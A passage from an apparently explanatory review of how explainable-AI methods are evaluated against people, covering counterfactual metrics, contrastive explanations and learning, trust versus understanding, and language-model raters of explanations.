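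CounterEval suggests that the usual metrics have an important gap because they don't measure whether a person could carry out the change. It also gives little support for treating the shortest explanation as the best, since people gave higher satisfaction ratings to more complete explanations. Domnich and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred explanations that combined several causes for everyday events. A counterfactual that changes one feature gets the best possible sparsity score, but a reader may find it too shallow. Ratings also differed between people with and without medical or machine-learning backgrounds, so a metric fitted to one group's preferences may not work for another.

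### Contrastive explanations and learning

The best evidence on contrastive explanations concerns what people learn from them. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues had 628 people choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters with different goals and abilities. Participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with an AI's help, then five more alone. The researchers measured learning by how well participants did on the last five tasks, adjusting for how well they did on the first five.

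Some participants saw an ordinary explanation, which lists the reasons for the AI's choice. Others saw a contrastive one, which compares that choice with another exercise, called the foil. The researchers chose the foil by predicting what most people would wrongly choose, by picking an exercise at random, or by asking participants for their own answer first.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct answers afterwards |
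|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% |
| Contrastive, participant's own answer | 43% |
| Contrastive, predicted answer | 47% |

People learned significantly more with a predicted foil than with an ordinary explanation (p = 0.02). A random foil did barely better than the ordinary explanation, so adding an alternative seems to have contributed little by itself. The difference between the predicted and random foils was not quite significant (p = 0.09), so there is some doubt about how much the quality of the foil matters. Researchers who score contrastive heat maps with random foils may be testing the version that helps people least.

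The contrastive explanations didn't improve decisions made with the AI's help. Participants were right 56% of the time with a contrastive explanation that used a predicted foil and 58% of the time with an ordinary explanation. When the AI was wrong, both groups followed it 58% of the time. The design made these mistakes hard to catch, because the foil was then an even worse choice than the AI's suggestion.

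The study also did not test faithfulness. Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI with a formula fitted to an expert's choices, so they could work out directly where two exercises differed. A language model then turned those differences into sentences. The result shows that correct contrastive information can help people learn, but it would apply to a contrastive heat map of a real network only if the heat map were correct.

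Results elsewhere are mixed. According to *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), contrastive explanations improved decisions in an emotion-recognition task but didn't align people's trust in the AI with their own perception in another setting. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) mentions a study of self-driving cars in which contrastive explanations didn't improve understanding more than ordinary ones did, but helped people judge who was responsible for a collision or near miss.

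### Has anyone checked a contrastive metric against people?

No metric that measures the gap between two classes seems to have been checked this way. Yin and Neubig, working on text, and Wang and Vasconcelos, working on images, came close. Each tested contrastive explanations against an answer key and, in a separate experiment, on people. The contrastive method did well on both tests in both studies, but separate experiments don't establish that the explanations with better scores were the ones that helped people more.

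*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* compared people's reactions with a simpler automatic measure, explanation length. The software agents it studied choose actions based on explicit beliefs and goals. A full explanation lists every factor behind an action, while a contrastive one leaves out those that would also have led to the foil. In 1,000 computer-generated decision trees, contrastive explanations were much shorter, especially when the full explanation was long. The researchers expected people to prefer contrastive explanations because they were shorter.

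One study compared contrastive explanations with full ones in six short scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone, and analysed answers from 104 people. Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the last two. Their ratings of quality and level of detail didn't differ significantly between the explanations in any scenario. Brevity, which a computer can measure, was therefore a poor guide to which explanation people preferred.

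### Liking, understanding and deciding

The same study illustrates why researchers need to distinguish between different human measures. People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind of explanation led to significantly more trust than no explanation. More trust is also not always better, because a good explanation of a bad decision should reduce trust.

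In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, how much people learned did not correlate with how competent they felt, and had a very weak negative correlation with how much they enjoyed the task (r = −0.09). A satisfaction survey would therefore not have detected the main benefit of the contrastive explanations. People who felt more connected to the AI were more accurate overall but also more likely to follow its mistakes.

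Counterfactual explanations show similar splits. Domnich and colleagues cite an experiment by Van der Waa and colleagues in which counterfactuals raised satisfaction and trust but didn't significantly improve people's predictions of the model. In an experiment by Wang and Yin, counterfactuals helped people understand the model's decisions but didn't reliably make them more confident or trusting. The two experiments used different tasks and measures, so they don't contradict each other. But in both, how well counterfactuals scored would have depended on which outcome a metric tracked.

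This also limits attempts to replace human raters with language models. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate explanations from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and the counterfactual method DiCE. It rated them on eight qualities from the viewpoint of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.693 with people's, much higher than any computed metric achieved in Liedeker and colleagues' study, although the two studies used different explanations and questions.

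One of the eight qualities was faithfulness. The language model received the explanation, the prediction, some of the input's values and a description of the task, but it couldn't run the explained model on a changed input. If a SHAP chart swapped the values of two equally plausible features, the language model couldn't detect the error.
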